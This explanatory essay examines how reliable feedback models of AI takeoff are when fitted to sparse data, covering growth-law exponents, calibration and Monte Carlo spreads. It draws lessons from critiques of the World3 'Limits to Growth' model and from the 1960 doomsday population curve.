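# How reliable are feedback models of AI takeoff that are fitted to little data?

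## What is a feedback model of AI takeoff, and what does fitting one involve?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating part of human cognitive work to far exceeding people at it. No one has observed a takeoff from start to finish, so forecasts of its date and speed rely on models. Many of these are feedback models, which are sets of equations in which the level of a quantity affects its own later growth, directly or through other quantities. In the central feedback loop for AI, better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI. Economists and engineers have long used equations of this type. Their use in forecasting has been controversial, and the best-known case is World3, the simulation behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. The equations also need numerical values, and the AI data that could supply them cover a few years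 at a few companies.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later treated this as a question about growth rates, asking what an AI gains by reinvesting its cognitive work in its own improvement. Growth economics already had a law for a similar question. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe technological progress when new ideas get harder to find, a difficulty Good's argument did not address. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, put growth laws of this type, one for software and one for chips, into a simulation of the whole economy. He used it to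 estimate how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

### The growth law

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives Jones's law in this form:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Applied to AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, measured relative to a base year. It rises as developers need less compute (computing work on chips) to reach a given level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives one simple way to measure it. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a language model to the standard of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700, so A rose from 1 to 700 on that measure. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. L is research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive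 each researcher is.

The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) matter most. λ measures how much faster progress gets when research effort rises. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress made in a year; if it is 0.5, progress rises only about 1.4 times. Ord keeps λ at or below 1, since people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. β measures how much harder progress gets as A rises, because researchers find the easier ideas first. Dividing both sides of the law by A gives the growth rate of A, which is δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With β at 0.5, each doubling of A therefore cuts the growth rate by about 30%, unless L rises to compensate.

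Each exponent in a law like this one is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed.

If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, growth keeps slowing indefinitely. Jones explained the steady growth of real economies by population growth, which kept adding researchers. When A and labour both grow at steady rates, A's growth rate is λ/β times that of labour. The ratio λ/β is the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research doubles once.

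### When AI does the research

Now let AI systems do all the research. A given amount of compute, C, can run a certain number of AI researchers, and if the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many. Research labour is then:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's law gives:

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute is fixed, everything in front of the last term is a constant, so the speed of progress depends on A alone, with the growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Ord calls this exponent r, which can be confused with the ratio λ/β. He notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, in 1999 and 2003, made the same substitution long before the economists did, for AI labour that speeds up progress in chips.

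The exponent p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is equivalent to r exceeding 1 because β is positive. The growth rate of A is now proportional to A^(p−1). If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so efficiency keeps improving but more and more slowly in percentage terms. If p is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. If p is above 1, every gain raises the growth rate, and the solution of the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, called a singularity. A software intelligence explosion is progress that keeps accelerating in this way while hardware and human researchers are held fixed.

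Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.5, that A starts at 1, and that its initial pace would double it in a year.

| λ | r | p | A after 2 years | A after 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 194 | growth keeps slowing |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1,024 | one doubling a year for ever |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.4 | about 135,000 | infinite after 14.4 years |

A change of 0.1 in λ makes little difference after two years, but after ten years the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 700.

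Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes A will reach infinity; the usual view is that some limit the equation leaves out will apply first. Exponential curves also leave out such limits, and they are still useful for the early part of many processes. The modeller only has to defend the claim that the accelerating curve fits some substantial stretch of the rise better than equally simple alternatives would.

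A more serious problem is that the law may have the wrong form. Ord shows that if A grew at a speed of A × log(A), it would outgrow every exponential but never reach infinity in finite time. Jones's law cannot produce that outcome with any fixed p. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, questions whether λ is fixed. With a fixed λ, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion, but only so many research tasks can usefully be done at the same time. Epoch AI still thinks automating research would probably lead to an explosion, but it rejects the usual extrapolation.

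### Revenue, chips and the other loops

The exponent p is the sum of the effects of two loops. The part 1 − β is the direct effect of existing efficiency on new discoveries, and λ is the effect that runs through AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues generalise this by multiplying the elasticities along each loop, adding the results, and checking whether the total exceeds 1. The equation L = C × A assumes that capability rises one for one with algorithmic improvements, and research effort one for one with capability. Their version allows both relationships to vary.

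Compute grows too, because more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more compute. The added compute raises capability again by allowing larger training runs and more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can operate within a single company or across a whole economy. In Davidson's simulation, the "effective compute" of the largest training run is the product of software quality, the computing work that a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. All three grow faster as AI automates more tasks. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of the simulation, gives equations for goods, hardware research and software research. At each time step, these equations calculate output from capital, labour and effective compute, and that output determines how much capital, compute and automation are available in the next step.

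Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* splits the physical side into a loop through chip technology and a loop through chip production. It gives odds of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements, and the piece offers only qualitative explanations.

Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth can do so together. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive the general condition for explosive growth, which is that the technological and economic loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. To apply it, the modeller fills a square table with the elasticities that link each quantity to the growth of every other, then calculates the table's dominant eigenvalue.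 This eigenvalue plays the same role as p in the one-equation law, and the threshold is again 1. Adding the economic loops makes the model more realistic but requires estimating five more elasticities, by Cunningham and colleagues' count.

### Bottlenecks

The discussion so far has assumed that AI labour can replace every other input to research. Whether it can depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Davidson gives a simple example in which AI automates half of the tasks in some line of work. People move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice the labour, and output doubles as long as the AI systems keep up on their half. If the number of AI systems then grows without limit, any further gain depends on σ. With σ near 0, output rises no further because the human tasks limit it. With σ at about two-thirds, which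 corresponds to Davidson's best guess for the strength of the bottleneck, output can rise by up to another factor of four, to eight times its original level. With σ at 1 or above, there is no ceiling on output.

Compute for experiments may be the scarce input in software research, and it has that role in Davidson's model. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), who is not the Jones of the growth law, argues that the main factors in how far AI can speed up any field include the strength of bottlenecks, the share of research tasks that AI performs, and its productivity at those tasks.

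If σ is below 1, p is also no longer constant. As AI labour becomes abundant, adding more of it increases research effort less and less, so a loop that accelerates today can stop accelerating later. Cunningham and colleagues describe temporary "growth spurts" of a related kind, in which AI speeds up work on some algorithms until the ones it cannot improve limit overall progress.

### Estimation, calibration and random draws

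Modellers get their parameter values in two main ways, estimation and calibration. In estimation, or fitting, they look for the values that bring the equations closest to a historical series. Davidson, for example, fitted a growth law for chips to past research spending and past gains in computing per dollar. In calibration, they take the values from outside estimates or from judgement.

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate r from two growth rates. On a steady growth path, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take from earlier work an estimate that efficiency triples each year. Staff at the leading companies and compute for experiments also roughly triple each year, so they assume that research effort as a whole does too. The two growth rates are then equal and r = 1, which in the simple law is the border between slowing and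 accelerating growth. They call their calibration very rough, and they do not know how the companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. A slightly different efficiency estimate would have put r above or below 1.

Some inputs have no historical data series. Davidson's simulation requires an estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can perform a fifth of them. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, but he regards anything from about ten times to about a hundred million times as plausible. He describes these figures as guesses only weakly informed by evidence from biology and machine learning.

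Modellers handle uncertainty this large with Monte Carlo simulation. They run the model many times, each time drawing the parameters at random from chosen ranges, and report the spread of the results. Davidson ran his model 10,000 times. For each parameter he picked a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, and gave equal probability to the ranges below and above the best guess. He also chose how strongly the parameters were correlated.

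The output is a table of percentiles. Davidson checks his draws against observation in only one way, by redrawing most of the parameters if a combination implies that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. Otherwise, the spread of the output reflects the widths he chose for the input ranges and whatever evidence informed them, so the percentiles are not comparable to a measurement's error margins. When he replaced the distribution for the compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks with one whose median was 100,000 times lower, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, without any new observation of the world. Every draw also uses the same equations, so a doubt about the equations themselves, such as Epoch AI's about a fixed λ, does not widen the spread.

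### Sparse data, and the charge against the models

AI developers publish many benchmark scores, but long, varied records of what goes into research and what comes out are scarce. The headcount estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected cover a handful of companies between 2022 and 2025, and show staff growing two- to threefold a year. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The researchers found no data on the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems.

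When staff, chips and efficiency all grow together at similar rates, many estimates of how much each one contributed fit the data about equally well. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. Another year of the same trend at the same companies would do little to fix it, but a year in which chips stalled while staff kept growing would help much more.

The criticism is that feedback models of takeoff turn guesses into precise long-run dates. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that in a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research together with 5% automation in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. How informative that figure is about the world, and not just the model, depends on how tightly the evidence constrains the parameters. Small changes in a parameter can change the result greatly. In the table's example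 of the one-equation law, raising p from 1.1 to 1.2 halves the wait for the singularity, from 14.4 years to 7.2, and lowering it to 1 means there is no singularity.

All of this can happen when modellers act in good faith. Davidson wrote that his probabilities were "massively in flux", and Cunningham and colleagues stress that their data and equations may be wrong. The criticism also need not count against a model if its users want only a conditional answer, such as whether progress would accelerate if r were 1.2. It does apply when someone quotes a date, because the date depends more on the modeller's choices than on anything anyone has observed.

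## What did critics find wrong with the world models of the 1970s, and has the record proved them right?

The complaint that modellers turn guesses into dates is older than AI forecasting. In the 1970s, economists, engineers and a research group at the University of Sussex made it about two computer models of the whole world. Those models covered the years 1900 to 2100, so we can now compare their projections with half a century of data.

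### World2 and World3

Both models came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Jay Forrester had started there as an electrical engineer working on automatic control. He later applied feedback to companies and cities, and named the method system dynamics. In 1970 he attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials worried about global problems, and sketched a model of the world on the flight home. That sketch became World2, which he published in *World Dynamics* (1971). His former student Dennis Meadows led the team that enlarged it into World3 and presented the results to the public in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). In the opening chapter, *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, they asked whether population growth causes industrialisation or the other way round, and argued that the way to answer this was to understand the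 whole system at once.

The science writer Brian Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, describes World3 from the inside, having translated its program line by line into a modern language. It has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. Each sector contains stocks, such as people, farmland or industrial capital, and the computer updates every stock in small steps of time:

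new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

Only 12 of the roughly 150 equations have this form, and another 21 set the flows. Those 33 have to balance, since the number of people can change only through births and deaths. The remaining equations carry information from one part of the model to another, and no conservation law restricts them. Life expectancy, for example, depends on health services, food, pollution and crowding. The modellers multiplied these four effects and then kept the answer between 20 and 80 years. Adding the effects instead would have given a very different result if one of them fell to zero. Hayes counts more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values in the program, all of which had to come from knowledge of the real world.

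Two loops in the model drive growth. More people have more children, and more industrial capital produces more output, part of which goes into still more capital. Other parts hold growth back. Farmland has a maximum, and the stock of non-renewable resources can only fall.

The "standard run" uses the modellers' best estimates throughout. Population and industry grow through the twentieth century while resources run down, and then industrial output declines. *Recalibration of limits to growth*, by Nebel, Kling and colleagues, describes how investment in agriculture drops with it, food runs short and the death rate rises. Population peaks at about 7 billion and falls before the middle of this century. The modellers called this pattern overshoot and collapse: a quantity passes the level its surroundings can support, then drops steeply instead of levelling off. When they doubled the initial stock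 of resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse.

### Where did the relations come from?

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who much later tested economic data for signs of an AI-driven acceleration, reviewed Forrester's World2 model in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973). He complained that "not a single relationship or variable" in the model came from real data or earlier research. In one of the checks behind this complaint, he plotted birth rates against gross national product (GNP) for several countries, then added World2's curve for how population responds as people consume more goods other than food. The curve did not match the points, and he concluded that Forrester's assumption was wrong. *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018), by the chemist Ugo Bardi, a defender of *The Limits to Growth*, reproduces both the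 complaint and this check.

Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, had a related objection, which the blogger eoinaldo recounts in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*. In World2, population growth rises with income, but the opposite had happened in countries going through the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that has accompanied rising wealth.

Forrester, Low and Mass answered Nordhaus in 1974. They pointed out that the curve in his plot held crowding, pollution and food supply fixed, while in real countries all of these had changed along with income, so the two were not comparable. When they ran the complete model, birth rates and GNP moved together roughly as they did in the data. Myrtveit reached the same conclusion in a 2005 re-examination.

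Forrester and his colleagues were right that a curve with everything else held constant need not resemble a scatter plot of countries, where other things vary too. But if crowding, food and pollution all change along with income, the country data cannot isolate the effect of income, and Forrester must have got his curve from somewhere else. The complete model's success does not identify the curve either, because many combinations of curves would reproduce the same broad pattern.

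Nordhaus also objected that, under World2's production equations, doubling both the blast furnaces and the ore fields would quadruple the output of pig iron. The answer to this objection is weaker, because Bardi says that the model's other equations correct for the problem but does not demonstrate it.

The slogan "without data" was nearly fair to World2. Sam Cole, a member of the Sussex group, found that the only real data Forrester appeared to have used were the world population figures for 1900 and 1970. The slogan was unfair to World3, for which Meadows's team collected a large amount of published data and described it in a technical volume in 1974. Nordhaus himself had softened the charge by the time he wrote about the model's second edition in *Lethal Model 2* (1992). He praised the documentation and accepted that the team had tried to calibrate some equations, such as the one for population,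 but still objected that they had not estimated the equations for human behaviour statistically.

The World3 data were uneven in quality. Cole complained that the team had inferred changes over time from comparisons between countries at a single date, which assumes that a poor country will come to behave like today's rich ones as its income grows. Donella Meadows, the book's lead author, called some of the constants "pure guesses", according to Wikipedia. She also listed a fixed ratio of capital to output among the structural assumptions she found most doubtful.

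Nordhaus also found a problem with units in the 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*. The book recommended an average industrial output of $350 per person a year and equated this with the level in South Korea. Nordhaus pointed out that South Korea's output per person was then $7,190. Dennis Meadows explained to him that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus calculated that the figure was still too low by a factor of 11.

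### Small changes, different futures

The guessed constants mattered because the results depended heavily on some of them, as Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976) showed in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*. They changed each parameter slightly to find the most influential ones, then changed several of those together. Changing three by 10% each, from 1975 onwards, was enough to avert the collapse of world population in the model.

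*Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) reproduces some of these runs. The three parameters were the amount of industrial capital needed per unit of output (the capital-output ratio that Donella Meadows distrusted), the share of industrial output that goes to consumption, and the average lifetime of industrial capital. All three affect how quickly capital builds up, which sets how fast the economy uses its resources. In one run Vermeulen and De Jongh raised the first two by 10% and cut the lifetime by 10%, and in another they did the reverse. In further runs they also changed the length of people's reproductive lives and the family size they desire.

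An error of 10% in a poorly sourced parameter is ordinary by the estimates of Heath and colleagues, who used the 1974 technical volume to judge how far off each parameter might be. Where they could not calculate a standard deviation from the data, they set it at 15 to 20% of the parameter's value if that value came from intuition or a single source, and lower if it came from several. They admit that these figures are essentially arbitrary.

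Three such errors, all in the helpful direction, are much less likely than one if they are independent. If 10% is one standard deviation, a normally distributed parameter is at least that far off in a given direction about 16% of the time, and the chance that three independent parameters all are is about one in 250. The chance would be much higher if the errors were correlated, which is easy to imagine because all three parameters describe industrial capital.

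The critics were right that the model's numbers were unreliable. Heath and colleagues ran the model a million times, drawing every parameter independently. The standard deviation of population reached 0.43 of the 1970 population, or about 1.5 billion people. The corresponding figures were 0.54 for industrial output per person and 3.6 for pollution. By 2030 the middle 90% of the runs spanned 3.76 billion people.

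The shapes held up much better. Heath and colleagues report that more than 95% of the runs had nearly the same shape, with growth followed by decline. Part of their evidence is that the percentile lines all look alike. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a percentile line joins values from different runs at different dates. The hundred individual runs they plotted are better evidence. Most follow a path like the standard run's, and population rises slowly through the whole period in only two.

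Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021), in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model*, argue that the early sensitivity work led to some incorrect conclusions because it assessed the parameters too generically, citing Vermeulen and De Jongh in particular. They do not specify which conclusions were wrong in their one-page conference abstract. The findings of 1976 and 2019 are in any case compatible, because changing a few parameters together can prevent the collapse, but independent random errors seldom change them that way.

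### The equations themselves

All million runs used the same equations. If those equations make collapse almost inevitable, the stability of the shape is only a fact about the model. Heath and colleagues acknowledge that World3 has no sector for renewable resources, and they say this alone nearly guarantees a collapse. They also suspect that such simplifications cause larger errors than the parameters do.

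Nordhaus made the point with a much smaller model. Suppose output depends on labour, natural resources, land and capital, with elasticities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Land is fixed, and capital stays in proportion to output. Population grows at rate n, the use of resources shrinks at rate m, and technology improves at rate h. Output per person then grows at the rate:

(h − 0.2n − 0.1m) / 0.8

The two negative terms are the drag from fixed land and the drag from dwindling resources. Nordhaus assumed that population grows by 1% a year and resource use falls by 0.5% a year, so technology has to improve by more than 0.25% a year for living standards to rise. The table shows the results of his formula above and below that threshold.

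| Improvement in technology per year | Growth of output per person per year | Output per person after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.31% | 0.73 |
| 0.2% | −0.06% | 0.94 |
| 0.3% | +0.06% | 1.06 |
| 1% | +0.94% | 2.5 |

Nordhaus says World3 allows no continuing technological progress, which puts it in the top row. He gives the historical rate of progress in developed countries as 1 to 2% a year. The threshold works like p = 1 in the growth law for AI research. Living standards decay on one side of it and grow indefinitely on the other, but close to the threshold the two paths look almost the same for the first few decades.

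Nordhaus changed a second assumption. His formula sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, so capital and labour can always make up for scarce resources. If the elasticity is below 1 and technology does not improve, output eventually shrinks as fast as the supply of the scarce resource.

Meadows's team had tested their model by doubling resources, doubling farm output and removing the limits on pollution. Nordhaus argues that none of these changes addresses the cause of the decline, since none introduces continuing progress or easier substitution. The team did publish a scenario with much better technology in every sector, in which population levels off and the decline doesn't begin until the end of the simulated period. That result supports Nordhaus's view that technology is the decisive assumption.

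His own model does not prove that growth will continue, as he acknowledges. He calls this an empirical question about how fast technology improves and how easily inputs replace one another. The Sussex group's alternative had the same weakness. They also thought that technical and social progress could keep pushing back the limits, and MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, accuses them of demanding precise data from MIT while taking progress on faith. MacNeil is hostile to their optimism about growth, but the inconsistency matters whichever side one favours, because replacing an assumption of no progress with one of endless progress changes the forecast without adding evidence.

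### Running the models from other dates

The most famous test of the world models appears in the Sussex group's 1973 critique, *Thinking about the Future*, published in America as *Models of Doom*. According to eoinaldo, Cole and the mathematician Robert Curnow found that the model gave unrealistic results for the past when they ran it backwards, and that it collapsed in 1970 when they started it in 1850 instead of 1900. The writer Kevin Kelly later similarly claimed that World3 collapses about a century after its start when it is run from 1600 or 1800. No such collapses took place, so these results seem to refute the model decisively.

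Running a model backwards is a poor test of it. Turner (2014) rightly replies that a model can run forwards properly even if it fails in reverse. For example, the law of cooling predicts well how a hot cup of coffee approaches room temperature. But once the coffee is at room temperature, the law cannot recover how hot it was an hour earlier, because tiny errors in the final reading become enormous errors in the answer. Any model in which different starting points converge has this problem.

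Starting the model earlier and running it forwards is a fairer test, but the result depends on the starting values. Apart from a few dated switches, such as a change in the effect of health services in 1940, World3's equations do not refer to the calendar year. Entering the values for 1900 and labelling the first year 1850 therefore produces the standard run fifty years early. Difficulties that the standard run places in about 2020 then appear in about 1970, which is the reported date. Kelly's century-long delay, which is the same from either starting year, also fits this explanation. A real hindcast uses data up to a past date to predict what came next, so one starting in 1850 would use that year's population, capital and farmland.

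eoinaldo gives the starting values for neither test, and does not make clear whether the 1850 result came from World2 or World3. The reported collapses may therefore come from a failed hindcast or from a relabelled standard run. They are too uncertain to carry much weight.

Donella Meadows conceded that the model could not simulate the world from the Industrial Revolution to whatever comes after it. If so, a run that starts in 1600 or 1800 is outside the model's range, and a collapse in that run is weak evidence against it. The same limit affects its projections, because the standard run extends to 2100 and a model that cannot represent one industrial revolution gives no guidance about the effects of another.

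Neither the original team nor those who later updated World3 put it through this kind of test, as eoinaldo notes. Meadows defended the constants on the grounds that the model matched actual trends from 1900 to 1970, according to a report in Creative Computing (1976). But the team had used historical data to set the constants, so the match shows that the calibration worked and is little evidence about whether the equations would hold after 1970.

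### Modes of behaviour or dates?

The Meadows team's general answer to complaints about precision was that World3 showed how the world system tends to behave, and that its graphs were "not exact predictions of the values of the variables at any particular year" (page 93 of the 1972 book, quoted by MacNeil). But on page 126, in a passage that Nordhaus quotes, they wrote that without a major change "population and industrial growth will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

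The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since one concerns a century and the other a year. But "certainly" is a strong word for a result that depends on leaving out continuing technical progress. The team also claimed to have reached the same conclusion under every assumption they tested, but this is reassuring only if they tested the assumptions that mattered.

Allen's RAND paper *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable the model was for making policy. Early readers also had to accept or reject the model's conclusions without being able to inspect most of the numbers, because the popular book came out two years before the full technical report (Purvis, *The Limits to Growth*).

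In the baseline run of the sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, as Nordhaus describes it, food production per person peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40% over three decades. No such fall occurred. Heath and colleagues found that United Nations figures for calories per person agreed closely into the 2010s with the standard run of 1972, which continues smoothly into the first decades of this century. The updated version was therefore a worse guide to the date of a food crisis than the original.

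Defenders can say that the team never offered that run as a forecast. This is a reasonable defence of World3 as a tool for exploring types of behaviour, and the million runs of 2019 support it, since the shapes varied much less than the numbers. But the case for the model then depends entirely on whether its equations are right, because they determine the shape.

### What has happened since 1972

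In the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, growth lasts well into this century, so people who dismissed the book in the 1990s because the world had not collapsed were mistaken. Graham Turner (2008) found that data for 1970 to 2000 compared favourably with the standard run, and he reached the same conclusion in 2012 with ten more years of data.

Gaya Herrington's update gave a different answer. It began as a master's thesis, Branderhorst (2020), *Update to Limits to Growth*, and she published it as a paper in 2021. She used the 2005 version of World3 and added measures of human welfare and ecological footprint. Two other scenarios now fitted best: the run with doubled resources, which ends in a pollution crisis, and the run with much better technology, in which population levels off. Nebel and colleagues suggest that the change may come partly from the different versions of the model and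 slightly different methods of comparison. Even so, the same real-world trends can match both a severe collapse and a long plateau about equally well.

Nebel and colleagues refitted the model. They selected 35 parameters and compared the output with eight data series: population, industrial output, food, pollution, resource use, services, human welfare and ecological footprint. Most of the series covered fifty years. Their program changed one parameter at a time, kept whichever value reduced the total error most, and repeated this until further changes brought little or no improvement. The error fell by 18%, from 0.3318 in the standard scenario to 0.2719. The new run still ended in overshoot and collapse through resource depletion, and the collapse began between 2024 and 2030.

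An 18% gain is modest given how freely the parameters could vary, and the fit got worse for food, resource use and human welfare. For welfare, the error doubled. Some of the fitted values also make little sense. The share of potential workers in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. The time needed to develop land for cities and industry fell from ten years to about six months, while the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. Such values suggest that the program adjusted the parameters to compensate for faults in the equations or the data.

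The data are also flawed. Nebel and colleagues had to use carbon dioxide concentration as a stand-in for all pollution, and fossil fuel consumption for all non-renewable resources. They also found that different starting values led to different sets of parameters with similar errors. When they began with twice the stock of resources, the program settled on a larger stock than before and fit the data slightly better. Fifty years of data had not determined the size of the initial resource stock, even though the model collapses because that stock runs out.

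Heath and colleagues' comparison shows a similar problem. Population was about 11% above the standard run, and industrial output per person stayed close to it until the last few years. The series that agree best with the run are those that had simply kept growing. The stock of resources, whose depletion is supposed to trigger the collapse, was well above the predicted level.

Growth before the peak is weak evidence for what comes after it. The book's scenarios diverge mainly after 2020, and before then most variables follow similar curves whether or not the run ends in disaster. *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian apocalypticism*, a Foresight Institute blog post, objects that the data in Turner's population graph follow World3 because World3, up to that point, follows ordinary exponential growth. Heath and colleagues agree that a simple exponential would fit the population data just as well.

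An observation favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that the first made it more likely. Suppose someone in 1972 thought that collapse and continued growth were equally probable, and that both implied nearly the same population in 2020. After a close match in 2020, they should still have thought the two about equally probable. Nebel and colleagues calculated similar total errors for two runs in which the collapse has different causes, 0.3318 for the standard run and 0.3474 for the run with doubled resources, so the data do little to distinguish between them.

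The next few years will be more informative if researchers can separate a lasting decline from a temporary shock. Nebel and colleagues point to falling welfare and education indices around 2020, and to a rise in the death rate, as possible signs of the turning point. But these changes coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, and they also accept that World3 cannot reproduce such events.

### Four separate faults

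A model can have any one of these faults without the others, though the critics often presented their objections as a single verdict. Meadows's team could not have used better data to decide whether to include continuing technical progress. Heath and colleagues measured the effect of uncertain constants without testing the equations. A careful warning about dates would not have made any constant more accurate.

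| Fault | What to ask of a model | How far it applied to the world models |
|---|---|---|
| Relations without data | Where did each equation and constant come from? | To nearly all of World2, and to parts of World3 |
| Sensitivity | Do errors of ordinary size change the result? | Strongly to numbers and dates, much less to the shape of most runs |
| Untested structure | Would other defensible equations give the same long run? | Strongly: continuing technical progress can turn decline into growth |
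| Precise presentation | Do the modellers claim more than their evidence allows? | To the claims of certainty in 1972 and the dated food peak of 1992, despite the warnings in the book |

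## What happened when population and economic history were fitted with self-accelerating curves?

World3 needed more than 400 constants and starting values, but some feedback models have only one equation and a few constants. Modellers have fitted these simpler models to thousands of years of history. They describe a loop in which more people produce more ideas, and more ideas allow the world to support more people. Models of automated AI research use similar mathematics, with AI systems in place of people. Some forecasts from the models fitted to history are now old enough to check.

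### The doomsday curve of 1960

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. The engineers suggested the opposite for human beings, who can communicate and therefore cooperate against nature. They let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

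dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

If k is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. The solution is:

N = K / (T − t)^k

Here t is the current date and T is the date on which N becomes infinite. The engineers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that minimised the squared errors. They got K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and T = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The growth exponent p is 1 + 1/k, or about 2, and each doubling takes about half the time remaining before T. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

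They gave the date a margin of 5.5 years and said they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That 4% is measured in calendar time, and on their curve the population doubles infinitely many times in the last seven decades before the date. They also calculated the margin on the assumption that their equation was correct. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, thinks they were joking, since they chose a Friday the 13th.

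The table compares their formula with recorded population. Growth is the yearly average over the following decade.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.2% |

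For three decades the forecast looked too low. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* finds that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Both were right about the total. But by about the end of the 1970s, population was already growing more slowly than the curve predicted, and anyone who checked only the total would not have noticed until the mid-1990s, some fifteen years later. For October 2026, a month before the predicted date, the formula gives more than 1.5 trillion people, compared with an actual population of a little over 8 billion.

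Curves with different endings can fit the same history. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the model, gets a reasonable fit with doomsday near 2100. Its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, also gets a reasonable fit after adding a limit to growth.

### An economic explanation

The engineers had no economic theory behind their equation. Kremer (1993) supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. His theory starts from the fact that discovering an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use what they invent.

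A now stands for technology in general. With the amount of land fixed, Kremer sets output at A × N^α, where N is population and α is below 1. Income per person is then A × N^(α−1), which falls as more people share the land. Following Malthus, he assumes that population grows when income per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Population therefore settles at a level proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, doubling A lets the land support eight times as many people.

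Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at the rate g × N, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two assumptions gives:

growth rate of N = g × N / (1 − α)

This is the 1960 equation with k equal to 1.

Kremer tested it on population estimates from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 intervals. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he let the growth rate depend on N raised to some power, his estimates of that power ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on how he weighted the intervals and whether he included the last two. That puts p between 1.9 and 2.4, though he advised treating the estimates with caution.

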